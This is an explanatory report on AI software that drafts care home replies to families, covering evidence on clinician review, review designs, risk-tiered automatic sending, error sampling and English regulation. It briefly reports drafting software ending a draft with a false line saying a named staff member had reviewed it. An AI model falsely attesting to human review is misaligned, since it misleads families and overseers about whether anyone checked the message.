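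### Heavy editing doesn't show that anyone checked the facts

The pilots measured how often clinicians used a draft and how many words they changed, while the simulation measured how many known errors they caught. The amount of editing doesn't show whether clinicians caught the errors, because a clinician can change half the words in a draft and still leave its one false statement untouched.

Sharma and colleagues classified the changes their surgeons made, either by editing the text or by telling the software what to change. Most changes deleted unnecessary detail (63) or added details the draft lacked (43). Nine changed wording or layout, and 27, or 19% of the total, corrected wrong or unclear content. Some of these corrections were important. When a patient asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye, the draft's answer was no, and a surgeon changed it to yes.

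Measures of word overlap can be misleading. If a nurse cuts a friendly opening and two sentences of general advice from the podiatrist reply, the overlap drops sharply, but the false claim that the podiatrist visited remains. If she changes only "saw your mum" to "cancelled on your mum", she corrects the main error, but the overlap barely changes. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take the varied adjustments in Groningen as a sign of safe use. Their measurements can't support that, because nobody checked the drafts or the final messages for errors.

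Doctors' low use of AI drafts may have protected patients more than careful checking did. An error in a draft can't reach a patient if the doctor ignores the draft and writes her own reply, as clinicians at Stanford did about four times in five. As drafts improve and staff use more of them, this protection shrinks, and patients' safety depends more on reviewers spotting the remaining errors.

A statement that someone reviewed the message isn't evidence that anyone checked it either. In the example about knee and elbow pain, the software ended the draft with a line stating that a named member of staff had reviewed and edited it, though nobody had read it yet.

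### Does checking use up the time saved?

A manager might object that careful review defeats the purpose of the software, because a nurse who has to check every sentence against the notes could have written the reply herself.

The Groningen figures partly support this. Doctors who kept a substantial part of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds for those who started with a blank reply. But they first spent 53 seconds reading, compared with 34, and the total time was about the same. Hu and colleagues report a similar result from a trial in American primary care, where access to drafts increased reading time, didn't change reply time and made the replies longer.

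In New York, staff took a median of 24 seconds less per reply when they used a draft. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* notes that the time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset this. As a rough calculation, about 20 out of 100 messages got a reply, and if staff used the draft for 19% of those, they saved 24 seconds on about four replies, or roughly a minute and a half in total. Glancing at each of the 96 unused drafts for one second would cancel that saving. Staff also chose when to use a draft, so the faster replies may have been to easier messages.

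Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much editing small models would save if clinicians edited each draft into the reply they considered ideal. With a basic prompt, only 7% of an average draft's content was worth keeping, and the overall saving was about 10%, which extra training raised to 14%. Sarah Preum, a member of the team, warns in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor". Her colleague Tim Burdick, a family doctor, expects better models to let clinicians answer messages much more quickly, but he doesn't foresee replies going out without a clinician editing them first.

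There is also evidence that review can be faster than writing. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a small study of an orthopaedic clinic, doctors took 55 seconds to edit an AI-written note and 81 seconds to write one themselves, though these were notes about consultations, not replies to patients. Sharma and colleagues' surgeons averaged 28 seconds per answer when they could edit a draft directly and 52 seconds when they wrote from scratch. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, judged the answers that began as drafts more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm.

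The surgeons saved time almost entirely on drafts they didn't change. They edited only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took 50 seconds each, about as long as writing from scratch. The figures imply that the other 110 took about 21 seconds each, enough to read a question and a draft of about 60 words. That may be enough for general questions about cataract surgery, because an experienced surgeon knows the answers, but it would not be enough to find out whether a particular resident saw the podiatrist on Tuesday.

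Someone who writes a reply from scratch also has to look up the facts. A draft lets her skip that step, which may account for much of the apparent time saving. If she still looks everything up, the software saves her only the typing. If each reply took four seconds less, as in Groningen, the illustrative home would save less than two hours a month. If each took 24 seconds less, as with the surgeons, it would save ten hours, but probably because staff sent most drafts after a quick read.

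A tired nurse may value an AI draft that gets her started even if she finishes no sooner. Among the 73 Stanford clinicians who completed surveys before and after the pilot, the average mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and exhaustion scores also fell. The pilot had no comparison group, and fewer than half of the participants answered both surveys. Clinicians could also have felt less burdened because they were checking less, and the surveys can't distinguish that from a real benefit.

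### When the reviewer works in a care home

Garcia and colleagues' software did not draft replies to messages from a patient's representative, messages with attachments or messages in languages other than English. Nearly all family messages to a care home would fall into the first group. The Stanford results therefore come from a different kind of correspondence, in which the writer usually knows how the patient feels and the doctor mainly supplies medical knowledge.

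A senior carer can be better than a doctor at checking a draft reply about a resident's day. If she reads that a resident enjoyed the quiz, she may know at once that he is too deaf to follow it. Suspecting an error is the hardest step in checking, and she does it without effort, before opening the notes.

This advantage depends on her shifts. A carer who works weekdays has no more information about Saturday afternoon than the software does, and the person who does know may be asleep after a night shift. Familiarity can also mislead her. If a resident has eaten well for two years, "He had a good supper" seems so likely that she may approve it on an evening when he refused his food.

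The person checking a draft usually has limited clinical training. Suppose a daughter asks whether she can bring in ibuprofen for her father's sore knee, and the draft says yes. He takes a blood thinner, and the combination can cause serious bleeding. A nurse would probably stop the reply, but a senior carer might not know about the danger, and an administrator might not know which tablets he takes. A reviewer without clinical training may also hesitate to overrule a draft that sounds medically confident.

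In the Colorado survey, views of the drafts differed widely by role. Eight of 12 nurses thought the tool carried minimal risk of giving incorrect information, compared with 12 of 43 doctors and advanced practitioners and two of 14 medical assistants, who do clerical and basic clinical work. The groups are small, and English and colleagues suggest that doctors may receive more complex messages, which are harder for the software to answer. The nurses may have been right about the drafts they saw. A care home can't assume that staff with less training than a doctor will be either more or less suspicious of drafts.

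Sharma and colleagues propose having trained staff who aren't doctors check drafts first and pass risky or unclear ones to a doctor. A care home could divide the work similarly between carers, nurses and the manager. But the researchers didn't test their proposal, and it relies on the first reviewer recognising what she doesn't know. Nobody seems to have given carers or administrators drafts with planted errors to see how many they catch.

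The device a reviewer uses also matters. Sharma and colleagues asked nine surgeons to use a computer, but three did one session on their phones, and one of them explained that he always has his phone with him. All three found editing text on a small screen awkward. A care home manager on call on a Saturday night would probably use her phone too. She can read a draft and tap "approve" in seconds, but opening the care notes, finding the right day and comparing the entry with the draft takes much longer.

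Polished writing may also discourage corrections. One of the surgeons disliked editing drafts directly because any sentence he added had to match the grammatical standard of the rest, and he found it hard to see where to put it. A carer who writes less confidently than a surgeon could feel this more strongly. She may know that the resident spent the afternoon in tears, but decide not to add a plain sentence saying so to four polished paragraphs that describe his day as lovely.

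## Review designs that catch more errors

Besides asking nurses to read drafts carefully, a care home can choose who reviews each draft, what the reviewer sees next to it and what they must do before approving it. In *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, Lacey (2026) reports wide support in the sector for keeping a person in charge of AI output, but contributors also asked what meaningful review looks like in practice when staff are busy.

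Research only partly shows which review designs catch more errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most work on overseeing AI is either theoretical or uses artificial checking tasks. No published study seems to have tested any of the designs below on replies to care home families, so the evidence comes from hospitals, laboratories and airports.

### A named reviewer who knows the resident

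The system can send each draft to a nurse or senior carer who looks after the resident, rather than to a shared queue where whoever is free approves it, even if they hardly know the resident. A reviewer who knows the resident is likely to spot an invented detail, and may also know about a change that hasn't reached the care plan, such as a speech therapist's recent decision that the resident needs thickened drinks.

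This design is based on reasoning and has not been tested. DHSC's *More familiar carers and less travel under new social care plans* argues that familiarity helps care workers notice changes in a person's health sooner, but it makes this claim in support of a home care policy.

Experience seems to give some protection against wrong advice from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among the very experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Knowing a resident well is a different kind of expertise from reading mammograms, but a confidently worded draft could probably sway a senior carer too.

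The main drawback is delay. A carer who works 37.5 hours a week is in the building 22% of the time, so most drafts will arrive when she is away and must either wait or go to a deputy. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that a clinician who is present also needs the knowledge, mental space, authority and opportunity to intervene. In a care home, that means giving the carer a few minutes without call bells and permission to stop a reply without first asking the manager.

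### The source beside each claim

Busy reviewers are more likely to skip looking up the facts than any other step, so the software can show the facts next to the draft. Beside "The podiatrist saw your mum on Tuesday", for example, the screen shows the entry the sentence relies on, with its date and author. This design is most useful against invented details, because a sentence with no entry beside it stands out.

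Showing the source works less well when the source is real but wrong. The diary lists a podiatrist's visit on Tuesday, but a care note records that it was cancelled. A nurse who sees only the diary may approve the false sentence with more confidence than if she had seen no source, so the screen has to show every recent entry about the podiatrist, including the care note. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) explains that a citation lets a reader open the source, but she still has to judge whether it supports the sentence, without knowing which sentences are most likely to be wrong.

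Citations can also be faulty. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested this by asking language models which lines of a text supported an answer, then giving the same model only those lines and asking the question again. For roughly half of the citations, the model did not reach the same answer. A home should at least insist that the screen show the original entry word for word, since a model's summary could contain a new mistake.

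The same display could also list relevant entries that the draft omitted, such as a fall at six that morning. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a similar tool for questions about research papers. It splits an answer into claims, matches each to its evidence and shows what the answer left out. However, the paper notes that little research has examined how experts use such cues.

How the reviewer uses the sources also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a study of 36 people who supervised an AI system that writes software. They felt confident while missing hidden defects because they ran general checks that could not have exposed them. A box labelled "I have checked this reply" encourages the same kind of general check. Asking the nurse to tap the entry that proves each statement about health is more demanding, and might add 30 seconds to the review of a reply with three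 such statements. Nobody has tested this with care staff.

### The reviewer's own answer first

The system can hide the AI's draft until the nurse has written a short answer of her own, so that the draft doesn't steer her. Suppose a daughter asks whether her mother is eating properly. The nurse sees the question and the mother's records, and types "lost 3 kg since August, GP coming Thursday". If the draft then says only that the mother finished her lunch, the nurse can easily see what it left out. This design is meant to catch omissions and false reassurance.

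Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that these functions reduced over-reliance on AI advice significantly more than explanations did. The benefit was largest for people who enjoy effortful thinking. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that users gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best, so a home should expect staff to dislike the extra step and look for ways round it.

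A recent medical trial was less encouraging. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Some could use the AI from the start, while others had to record their own answers first. The first group averaged 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the first group scored about nine points higher.

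In that trial, however, the AI working alone scored at least as well on average as the doctors who used it, so following its advice was usually right. The trial measured diagnosis, so it is only weak evidence of whether a reviewer would notice an error in a draft reply. It does show that writing an answer first may not help. One reason may be that people stick to what they wrote. Doctors in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* tended to stay close to their own first list of diagnoses after seeing the AI's. A carer who has typed "eating fine" might likewise dismiss a draft that correctly mentions the weight loss.

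If the extra step takes 30 seconds, using it on 600 replies a month adds five hours. A home could reserve it for questions about health and incidents.

### Planted test errors

A manager can add a draft with a known error to the review queue. If a reviewer approves it, the system blocks the draft and shows the reviewer the missed error. The manager finds out from these tests what share of errors her staff catch, which she can't learn from counting edits. The tests may also keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare.

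The evidence for that second benefit comes from visual search. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and many attempts to prevent this have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. Some students also saw 50 extra displays that contained a T, scattered among 250 real ones, and learned afterwards where the T was. They found more of the real Ts with the extra displays than without them, and false alarms did not increase.

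A second experiment used two targets, T and O. The benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. If this holds for text, planting drafts with the wrong resident's name will make staff better at noticing wrong names, but won't help them notice when a draft leaves out a fall. The planted errors would also have to include omissions, outdated facts and unauthorised promises, and they would have to look real. Airports project images of weapons into X-rays of luggage for the same purpose, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners recognise some of the images as artificial.

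Adding one extra display for every five real ones would also require a lot of test drafts. A home that reviews 600 replies a month would need 120. Ten a month is more practical but gives only a rough measure. If staff catch eight of the ten, their true catch rate could be from about 44% to 97%, so the manager would need to combine results from several months. She should tell staff that test drafts exist, and the software must make it impossible to send one to a family.

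### A second model that checks the draft

Software can also check a draft before the nurse sees it. The most detailed test on patients' messages is *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), by Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues at Stanford. This team is unconnected with the cancer experiment, which a different Chen led. They extracted 246,588 message threads from October 2024 to January 2025 and, after cleaning, kept 146,681 sets across 11 specialties, each with a patient's message, an AI draft and the clinician's final reply.

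Doctors and researchers first wrote a list of 37 error codes. OpenAI's o3-mini then labelled 1,000 sets and proposed 13 more codes, and a physician reorganised the result. The final taxonomy has 59 codes, grouped into 24 subdomains and five domains: clinical reasoning, communication quality and readability, privacy and security, bias and stigmatisation, and accessibility. Codes include "Missed Escalation of Care", "Incorrect Patient Name in Greeting" and "Lack of Empathy".

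The checker works in two stages. In the first, a language model uses the patient's message and some information from the record to check whether the draft contains any error, and explains its answer. If it finds an error, the model receives the full taxonomy in the second stage and assigns one or more codes with a confidence score and a justification.

The Stanford team compared two versions. The basic version had only the material just described. The other version, which they call retrieval-augmented error checking, also received up to five similar past messages, matched by doctor, department and specialty, with the replies clinicians had sent. These examples show the model how that clinic usually handles such a question. A physician reviewed the search results for 56 messages and found the examples helpful about 86% of the time.

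Both versions checked 1,570 drafts that the researchers had not used to build the taxonomy. A physician then reviewed 100 of these drafts without being limited to the software's findings. Half of the 100 came from drafts that the software had flagged, so errors were more common in this sample than in ordinary use.

| Result on 100 drafts | Basic checker | Checker with past replies |
|---|---|---|
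| Drafts flagged (the physician found errors in 57) | 43 | 36 |
| Same set of error codes as the physician | 33 drafts | 50 drafts |
| Recall: share of the physician's error codes that the checker found | 29.4% | 57.8% |
| Precision: share of the checker's error codes that the physician also assigned | 22.7% | 44.0% |
| Recall for the broad domain only | 57.5% | 64.4% |
| Precision for the broad domain only | 46.7% | 59.5% |

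Past replies improved both recall (sensitivity) and precision (positive predictive value), and the F1 score, which combines them, rose from 0.256 to 0.500. But even the better checker missed 43 of the physician's 102 error codes and assigned 75 that the physician did not. Since it flagged 36 drafts and the physician found errors in 57, at least 21 faulty drafts went unflagged. The paper also reports an accuracy of 96.7%, but that figure counts as correct every code that neither the physician nor the checker assigned.

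The checker was weakest at catching breaches of the clinic's way of working, a kind of problem that a care home would have often. It missed many of these breaches because staff learn many of the rules from each other and nobody writes them down. It flagged communication problems in 32 drafts, twice as many as the physician, and privacy problems in seven drafts where the physician found none. All of these comparisons rely on one physician's judgement.

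The researchers also ran the better checker on drafts from clinicians' actual work. It found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians had used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they had discarded. Clinicians seemed to reject drafts with obvious faults, such as another patient's data. Missed escalation and missing advice about what to do if things got worse made up a slightly larger share of the errors in used drafts than in discarded ones. These differences were about one percentage point or less, and the software labelled the errors, so this is only weak evidence that reviewers overlook what a draft leaves out.

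The study did not test whether reviewers catch more errors when they see flags from a second model that checks the drafts. Reviewers might instead stop reading the drafts it doesn't flag. A home that uses a second model should therefore have reviewers look harder at flagged drafts and still review the rest. The second model also can't find errors in the care plan if it relies on that same plan. Running it costs little compared with staff time, but a larger share of its flags would be false alarms in a home where one draft in 25 is faulty than in a test where more than half were.

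### The case for sending some replies automatically

Waiting for a reviewer can harm people too. If a son asks at ten on Saturday night what time he can visit in the morning, an answer on Monday is too late. The few carers on duty have residents to look after, and approving an email about parking takes time away from them. CQC lists the extra workload from human oversight among the risks of AI.

Reviewing routine replies may also achieve very little. Suppose 900 of the illustrative home's monthly replies are routine and 0.5% of them contain a material error. A one-minute check that catches a third of errors would take 15 hours a month and catch one or two. It would also fill the reviewer's queue with correct drafts, and the visual search experiments suggest that she would miss a larger share of the faulty ones as a result.

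Council staff in Peterborough built Hey Geraldine, an assistant that answers questions using the expertise of an experienced occupational therapist. According to News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026), it answered more than 1,200 questions and saved around 15 minutes each time, or roughly 300 hours in all. These figures don't measure how many answers were right. Still, a home that requires a person to approve every message has to justify using an administrator's time for routine replies, such as those about visiting hours.

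### Which replies go out and which wait

The table shows how a home might divide its messages under risk-tiered release.

| What the family's message is about | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Visiting hours, parking, directions, the date of the summer fair | Sends fixed text |
| How to pay an invoice | Sends fixed text, with no details of the account |
| Health, including "How is Dad?" | Holds for the nurse |
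| Medicines, including whether a relative may bring some in | Holds for the nurse |
| Falls, injuries and other incidents | Holds for the nurse and tells the manager |
| Complaints, disputed fees, requests for a refund or discount | Holds for the manager |
| Safeguarding | Holds and contacts the manager at once |
| Death or end-of-life care | Holds and stops all automatic messages about the resident |
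| Anything unclear | Holds for whoever is on duty |

"Fixed text" means wording that the manager has approved in advance. The software chooses which text to send but can't rewrite it, so it can't invent a fact or agree to a discount. This restriction matters because, as Lee and colleagues found, freely written drafts did badly on clerical messages too. Fixed text can still be out of date. If a norovirus outbreak closes the home to visitors on Friday, families will still get the automatic invitation to visit on Saturday unless somebody changes it, so each text needs an owner and an expiry date.

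From January 2027, California law will make a similar distinction for clinics and other health facilities. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that these facilities may use automated systems to send reminders or help patients find information, but may not let AI independently perform clinical functions that require a licensed professional.

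A message on several subjects should follow the strictest rule that applies to any of them. If a daughter writes on Saturday evening to ask about visiting and whether her father is fit to go out to lunch, an automatic acknowledgement can give her the visiting hours and the phone number, but a nurse should answer the question about her father.

### When a held message waits too long

Holding a message for review makes it safer only if somebody reads it. In the illustrative home, 600 held messages a month is 20 a day, or an hour's work at three minutes each. If nobody reviews them at weekends, about 60 are waiting by the end of Monday. Those take three hours to review, and an urgent message, such as one about a hot, swollen leg, may be near the bottom.

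Every held message therefore needs a named reviewer and a deadline. A home might allow 30 minutes for a question about someone's health and one working day for a disputed invoice. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the system sends the message to a deputy and then to the manager on call, and the family gets a prewritten message with a number to ring. The system must never release the draft when time runs out, since that would send the riskiest replies unread at the busiest times.

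Drafts also become outdated while they wait for review. If the software writes "He is comfortable tonight" on Saturday evening and a nurse approves it on Monday, the message will describe the wrong night. When a nurse opens a draft that is more than a few hours old, the software should write a new one from the current notes.

### When a routine thread changes subject

A son asks about visiting on Sunday and gets the fixed text. He replies, "Thanks, see you then. Is Mum still refusing her tablets?" The subject line is still "Visiting hours", and software that sorts whole conversations may treat his question about the tablets as routine.

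The system should classify every new message on its own content. Under a stricter rule, which is safer and simpler, the software may answer the first message in a conversation, but a person reads any reply to an automatic answer. Staff will then receive many messages that say only "Thanks", but they can dismiss each in seconds. Once a conversation has touched on a subject held for human review, it should stay with a staff member until they close it.

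### Comparing the two arrangements

Suppose AI drafts 1,500 replies a month for a care home, and 60 contain a material error. If staff spend one minute checking each reply and catch a third of the errors, the work takes 25 hours a month and 40 errors still reach families.

With risk-tiered release, 900 routine replies go out automatically. At an error rate of 0.5%, they contain 4.5 errors on average. The other 600 replies contain the remaining 55.5. Staff check these for three minutes each, which takes 30 hours, and catch 80%, so 11.1 errors get through. The total is

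4.5 + 11.1 = 15.6,

or about 16 errors instead of 40, for five more hours of work.

That result depends on the software putting the faulty replies in the group that staff review. If it sorts no better than chance, the 900 automatic replies have the same 4% error rate as the rest and contain 36 errors. Staff miss about 5 of the other 24, so about 41 errors reach families.

| Arrangement | Staff time | Errors sent automatically | Errors missed in review | Total reaching families |
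|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute check of all 1,500 | 25 hours | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Three-minute check of all 1,500 | 75 hours | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Tiered, good sorting | 30 hours | 4.5 | 11.1 | about 16 |
| Tiered, sorting no better than chance | 30 hours | 36 | 4.8 | about 41 |
| Tiered, 5% error rate in automatic replies | 30 hours | 45 | 3 | 48 |

The tiered arrangement lets more errors through than the one-minute check if more than 35 of the 60 errors are in the automatic group. That margin is wide only because the slower check catches 80% of the errors it sees. If it caught half, the limit would fall to 20, and if it caught only a third, the tiered arrangement could never do better than the one-minute check. Most of the improvement comes from the extra time for difficult replies, and automation helps by freeing that time.

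No study has measured how many errors a three-minute check of a family reply would catch. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but misheard words are probably easier to notice than a plausible false sentence. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. At that speed, the 600 replies would take 45 hours.

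The sum also leaves out the five hours it would take to read the 900 routine emails at 20 seconds each. Someone should read them in case the software misfiled an urgent one. A home should also count serious errors separately, because one reply that tells a son his mother's head injury is nothing to worry about does more damage than sixteen that give the wrong visiting time.

Two systems can be almost equally accurate but differ widely in how well they separate safe cases from risky ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Before sending anything automatically, a home can let the software sort messages for a month or two while staff still approve every reply. The manager then counts the errors among the replies the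 software would have sent without review.

### What a clean sample proves

Once automatic replies are going out, the manager can read a random sample to check whether the assumed 0.5% error rate is realistic.

Suppose she reads 300 replies and finds no errors. The true rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 clean replies would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. Statisticians therefore put the 95% upper limit near 1%. A quick way to find this limit is to divide 3 by the number of replies in the sample. At 1%, the home would be sending about nine wrong automatic replies a month, so the clean sample does not show that the system is free of errors. It does not even confirm the 0.5% in the calculation, which would take about 600 clean replies. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000, more than three months of automatic replies.

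These limits assume that the manager notices every error in the sample. If she notices only half, 300 apparently clean replies put the upper limit near 2%. She needs to see the family's original email beside each reply, because a reply that gives the correct visiting hours is still a serious failure if it ignores a mention of chest pain. The sample must also be random, because replies that families complained about will overstate the error rate, and a batch from a quiet morning may understate it.

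A clean result applies only to the system that produced it. If the supplier changes the model or the home rewrites the model's instructions, the manager has to start the count again. A clean result is also weak evidence about rare kinds of message. If only four of the 300 replies concerned invoices, the manager can learn almost nothing from the sample about how the system handles them.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording how many AI-written research and code outputs have defects, how serious the defects are, how long people took to find them and whether anyone had reviewed the output. The same records would suit a care home. Contributors to Lacey's report also wanted accuracy checks to cover critical omissions, bias and respectful language.

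### Correcting a wrong message

When someone discovers a material error, a nurse or manager should first check whether it has put the resident or relative in danger. For example, if a reply said that a father could have orange juice when he needs thickened drinks, the nurse or manager should go to his room, then phone his daughter.

The manager should phone the relative about anything that affects health or safety, because the relative may not open a second email in time. The correction says what was wrong, what is true and what the relative should do now. A person should write any follow-up, instead of letting the same system send another cheerful message. If the home has sent information to the wrong person, the manager also asks the recipient to delete it and starts the home's data breach procedure.

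Next, someone looks for other families who may have received the same error. A text with outdated visiting information, for example, could have gone to 40 people. They can do this search only if the system stores each message with its draft, its sources, the software version and the name of anyone who approved it. Staff also have to correct the care plan or contact list that caused the error, or the software will repeat it.

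### Logging near misses

A near miss is an error that a reviewer catches before the reply goes out. If she only fixes the draft, nobody else learns from the error. One tap on a short list is enough to record it: invented detail, old record, wrong resident, omission, unauthorised promise, hurtful wording or private information. The 59 codes in the Stanford taxonomy would be too many for a carer at the end of a shift.

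A rise in near misses may mean that the software has got worse or that staff are checking more carefully. Planted errors can help show which. If staff catch the same share of planted errors as before but log twice as many real ones, the drafts have probably got worse. The manager should not use the log to rank staff, since people who expect blame will stop recording what they find.

### When to switch automation off

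In a template for overseeing AI that reads head scans, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists uncertainty about when to intervene among the risks. A carer who sees something odd at two in the morning should not have to decide whether it is serious enough to wake the manager. Anyone on duty should be able to stop automatic replies without permission, and the home can write down in advance when they must:

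- One automatic reply discloses private information or answers a message about a held subject: stop all automatic replies.
- A fixed text is wrong: stop that text.
- A resident dies, goes into hospital or becomes the subject of a safeguarding enquiry: stop automatic messages about that resident.
- The care records or contact list stop updating: stop every reply that relies on them.
- The supplier changes the model: hold all replies until the manager has checked a new sample.
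- The monthly sample of 300 contains four or more material errors: stop all automatic replies and look for the cause.

The last rule's limit of four errors in a monthly sample of 300 is a compromise between missing real problems and raising false alarms. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the rule will raise a false alarm in about one month out of 15. If the rate has risen to 2%, the rule will detect the change in about 85% of months. A limit of two errors would be more sensitive, but it would shut down a system that was working as expected in about 44% of months.

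After a shutdown, families still receive a fixed acknowledgement with the phone number, but no other reply goes out until a person has reviewed it. The illustrative home then has 50 replies a day to review instead of 20. At three minutes each, that takes two and a half hours, so the manager needs to know in advance who will review them. Only she should be able to switch automatic replies back on, after she has found the cause, fixed it and tested the fix on the messages that went wrong.

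## Who is responsible for an unreviewed message

In England, the company, charity or council that runs a care home is responsible for the messages the home sends, whether a carer or software wrote them. No English law specifically requires a person to read every AI-written message before it goes out, but the home's ordinary legal duties still apply, and a single unreviewed message can breach several of them.

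### What the regulator expects

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) registers and inspects care homes. In its statement on AI, last updated on 21 May 2026, CQC says it does not assess or approve specific technologies. A supplier therefore can't truthfully advertise a drafting system as "CQC approved".

CQC instead sets out eleven principles for providers, the organisations that run care services. Under the principle on human oversight, AI outputs and processes are "continuously monitored and evaluated". A manager could do that by reading a sample of last week's replies, so this principle doesn't require a check before sending. Another principle, that AI cannot replace human decision-making, is more restrictive. Giving the visiting hours involves no real decision, but refusing a refund does, and a person should make that decision.

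The statement is not itself law, but CQC links it to regulations that are, and gives five as examples. They cover quite different failures in family messages:

- Regulation 9, on person-centred care, includes giving people the right information to make choices. A reply based on an outdated care plan fails to do this.
- Regulation 10, on dignity and respect, protects privacy. A home could breach it by telling a son about his mother's incontinence against her wishes.
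- Regulation 11 concerns consent. If software records a daughter's "yes, go ahead" as consent to her father's flu jab, she may have had no power to give it.
- Regulation 12, on safe care and treatment, includes making sure that equipment such as AI is safe. Triage software that hides urgent emails is not.
- Regulation 17, on good governance, includes managing risks and monitoring outputs. A home that never looks at its automatic replies isn't doing either.

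A breach of Regulation 12 is a criminal offence if it causes a resident avoidable harm or exposes them to a significant risk of it. The home has a defence if it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence. Records of how it tested the software, sampled the replies and corrected mistakes would therefore be important evidence after an accident.

Inspectors may not find a problem before then. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, from June 2026 the CQC may give adult social care services rated Good a targeted assessment instead of a full inspection if nothing suggests that their quality is declining. These assessments focus on people's experiences, direct observation and selected records, so an inspector could see excellent care without checking the messages the home has sent.

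### What government guidance adds

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care*, published on 29 September 2026, is addressed to care providers. According to Dementia Community's *Updated guidance and resources published*, the guidance updates advice from an older website. Failing to follow it is not in itself an offence, but a home that ignored it would find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable steps.

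Under the guidance, if a home uses AI in care planning, a member of staff "must review the plan to make sure it's accurate". This instruction doesn't cover replies to families. Still, it makes little sense for a nurse to check a plan line by line and then let software paraphrase it to the resident's daughter without anyone checking the message.

The guidance also counts chatbots and sensors among the tools that providers already use in direct care. It overstates what sensors can do by describing AI as having "the capability to think independently", much like a human. A bedroom sensor only matches signals against a threshold or pattern. A manager who took the department's description literally might rely too much on the sensor and cut too many night checks.

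The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), followed on 20 November. It is mainly for councils that provide children's and adults' social care, but its principles also apply to other organisations that provide care, which would include care homes. DHSC lists governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight among its subjects, and it comes with a quick guide for practitioners. The guidance is non-statutory, so it can't create a legal duty to approve each message.

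Government departments follow a stricter rule on openness in their own services. *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in services* requires a team that runs a chatbot to make sure users understand that the answers don't come from a human and might be wrong, and know how to contact a person. Care homes aren't bound by this rule, but they could follow it at almost no cost.

### What counts as meaningful review

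Even where guidance calls for human oversight, staff have to work out what it involves. Contributors to Lacey's August 2026 report for the Social Care Institute for Excellence backed a "human in the loop" but asked what meaningful review looks like in busy practice. They wanted organisations to build review, amendment and sign-off into the work instead of assuming they will happen.

Lacey drew on four discussions with technology suppliers, two with sector organisations and a meeting on 5 August of 54 people, mostly from councils. He presents the results as an intelligence briefing, not formal research, and care homes had little part in it. The question of who is responsible still applies to care homes, because a quick tap on "approve" can be mistaken for human oversight.

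Some contributors worried more about interpretation than wording. They feared that when software infers something from what a person said, rather than just recording it, the inference would shape a professional's judgement even though she remained formally accountable. A nurse may face the same problem when a draft turns "ate half her lunch" into "her appetite is improving".

Eichler (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils and found that their views on who was responsible for oversight varied widely. The institute's researchers warned that, without clearer guidance, social workers may carry a disproportionate share of the risk for errors in AI-generated content.

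### The duty of candour

Regulation 20 of the Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014 requires care homes to be open and transparent about the care they provide. It also sets out how they must tell people about a notifiable safety incident. CQC doesn't include Regulation 20 among the examples in its AI statement, but the regulation applies whatever software a home uses.

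For a care home, a notifiable safety incident is an unintended or unexpected event during care that, in the reasonable opinion of a health care professional, appears to have caused certain kinds of serious harm. These include a death that the resident's illness doesn't explain, a change to the structure of the body, a shortened life expectancy, and pain, psychological harm or impairment that lasts at least 28 days. An event also counts if the resident needs treatment to prevent death or one of these injuries.

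Suppose a resident falls and breaks her hip at two in the morning. At seven, the family app automatically messages her daughter, "Mum had a little tumble but is resting now." The table compares the legal procedure with what such a system can do.

| What the home must do | What an automatic system can do |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the event is a notifiable safety incident | Flag it for a health care professional, who has to make the judgement |
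| Identify the right person: the resident, or someone lawfully acting for her if she has died or lacks capacity for the matter | Look up a contact, who may be the wrong person |
| Tell that person as soon as reasonably practicable, through a representative who speaks to them in person | Nothing that meets the requirement |
| Give a true account of all the facts known so far, explain what further enquiries are appropriate, and apologise | Prepare notes for the person who will have the conversation |
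| Offer reasonable support | Send contact details, which may be part of that support |
| Follow up in writing with the account, the apology and the results of any enquiries | Draft the letter for a person to check |
| Keep a written record and copies of the correspondence | Store them |
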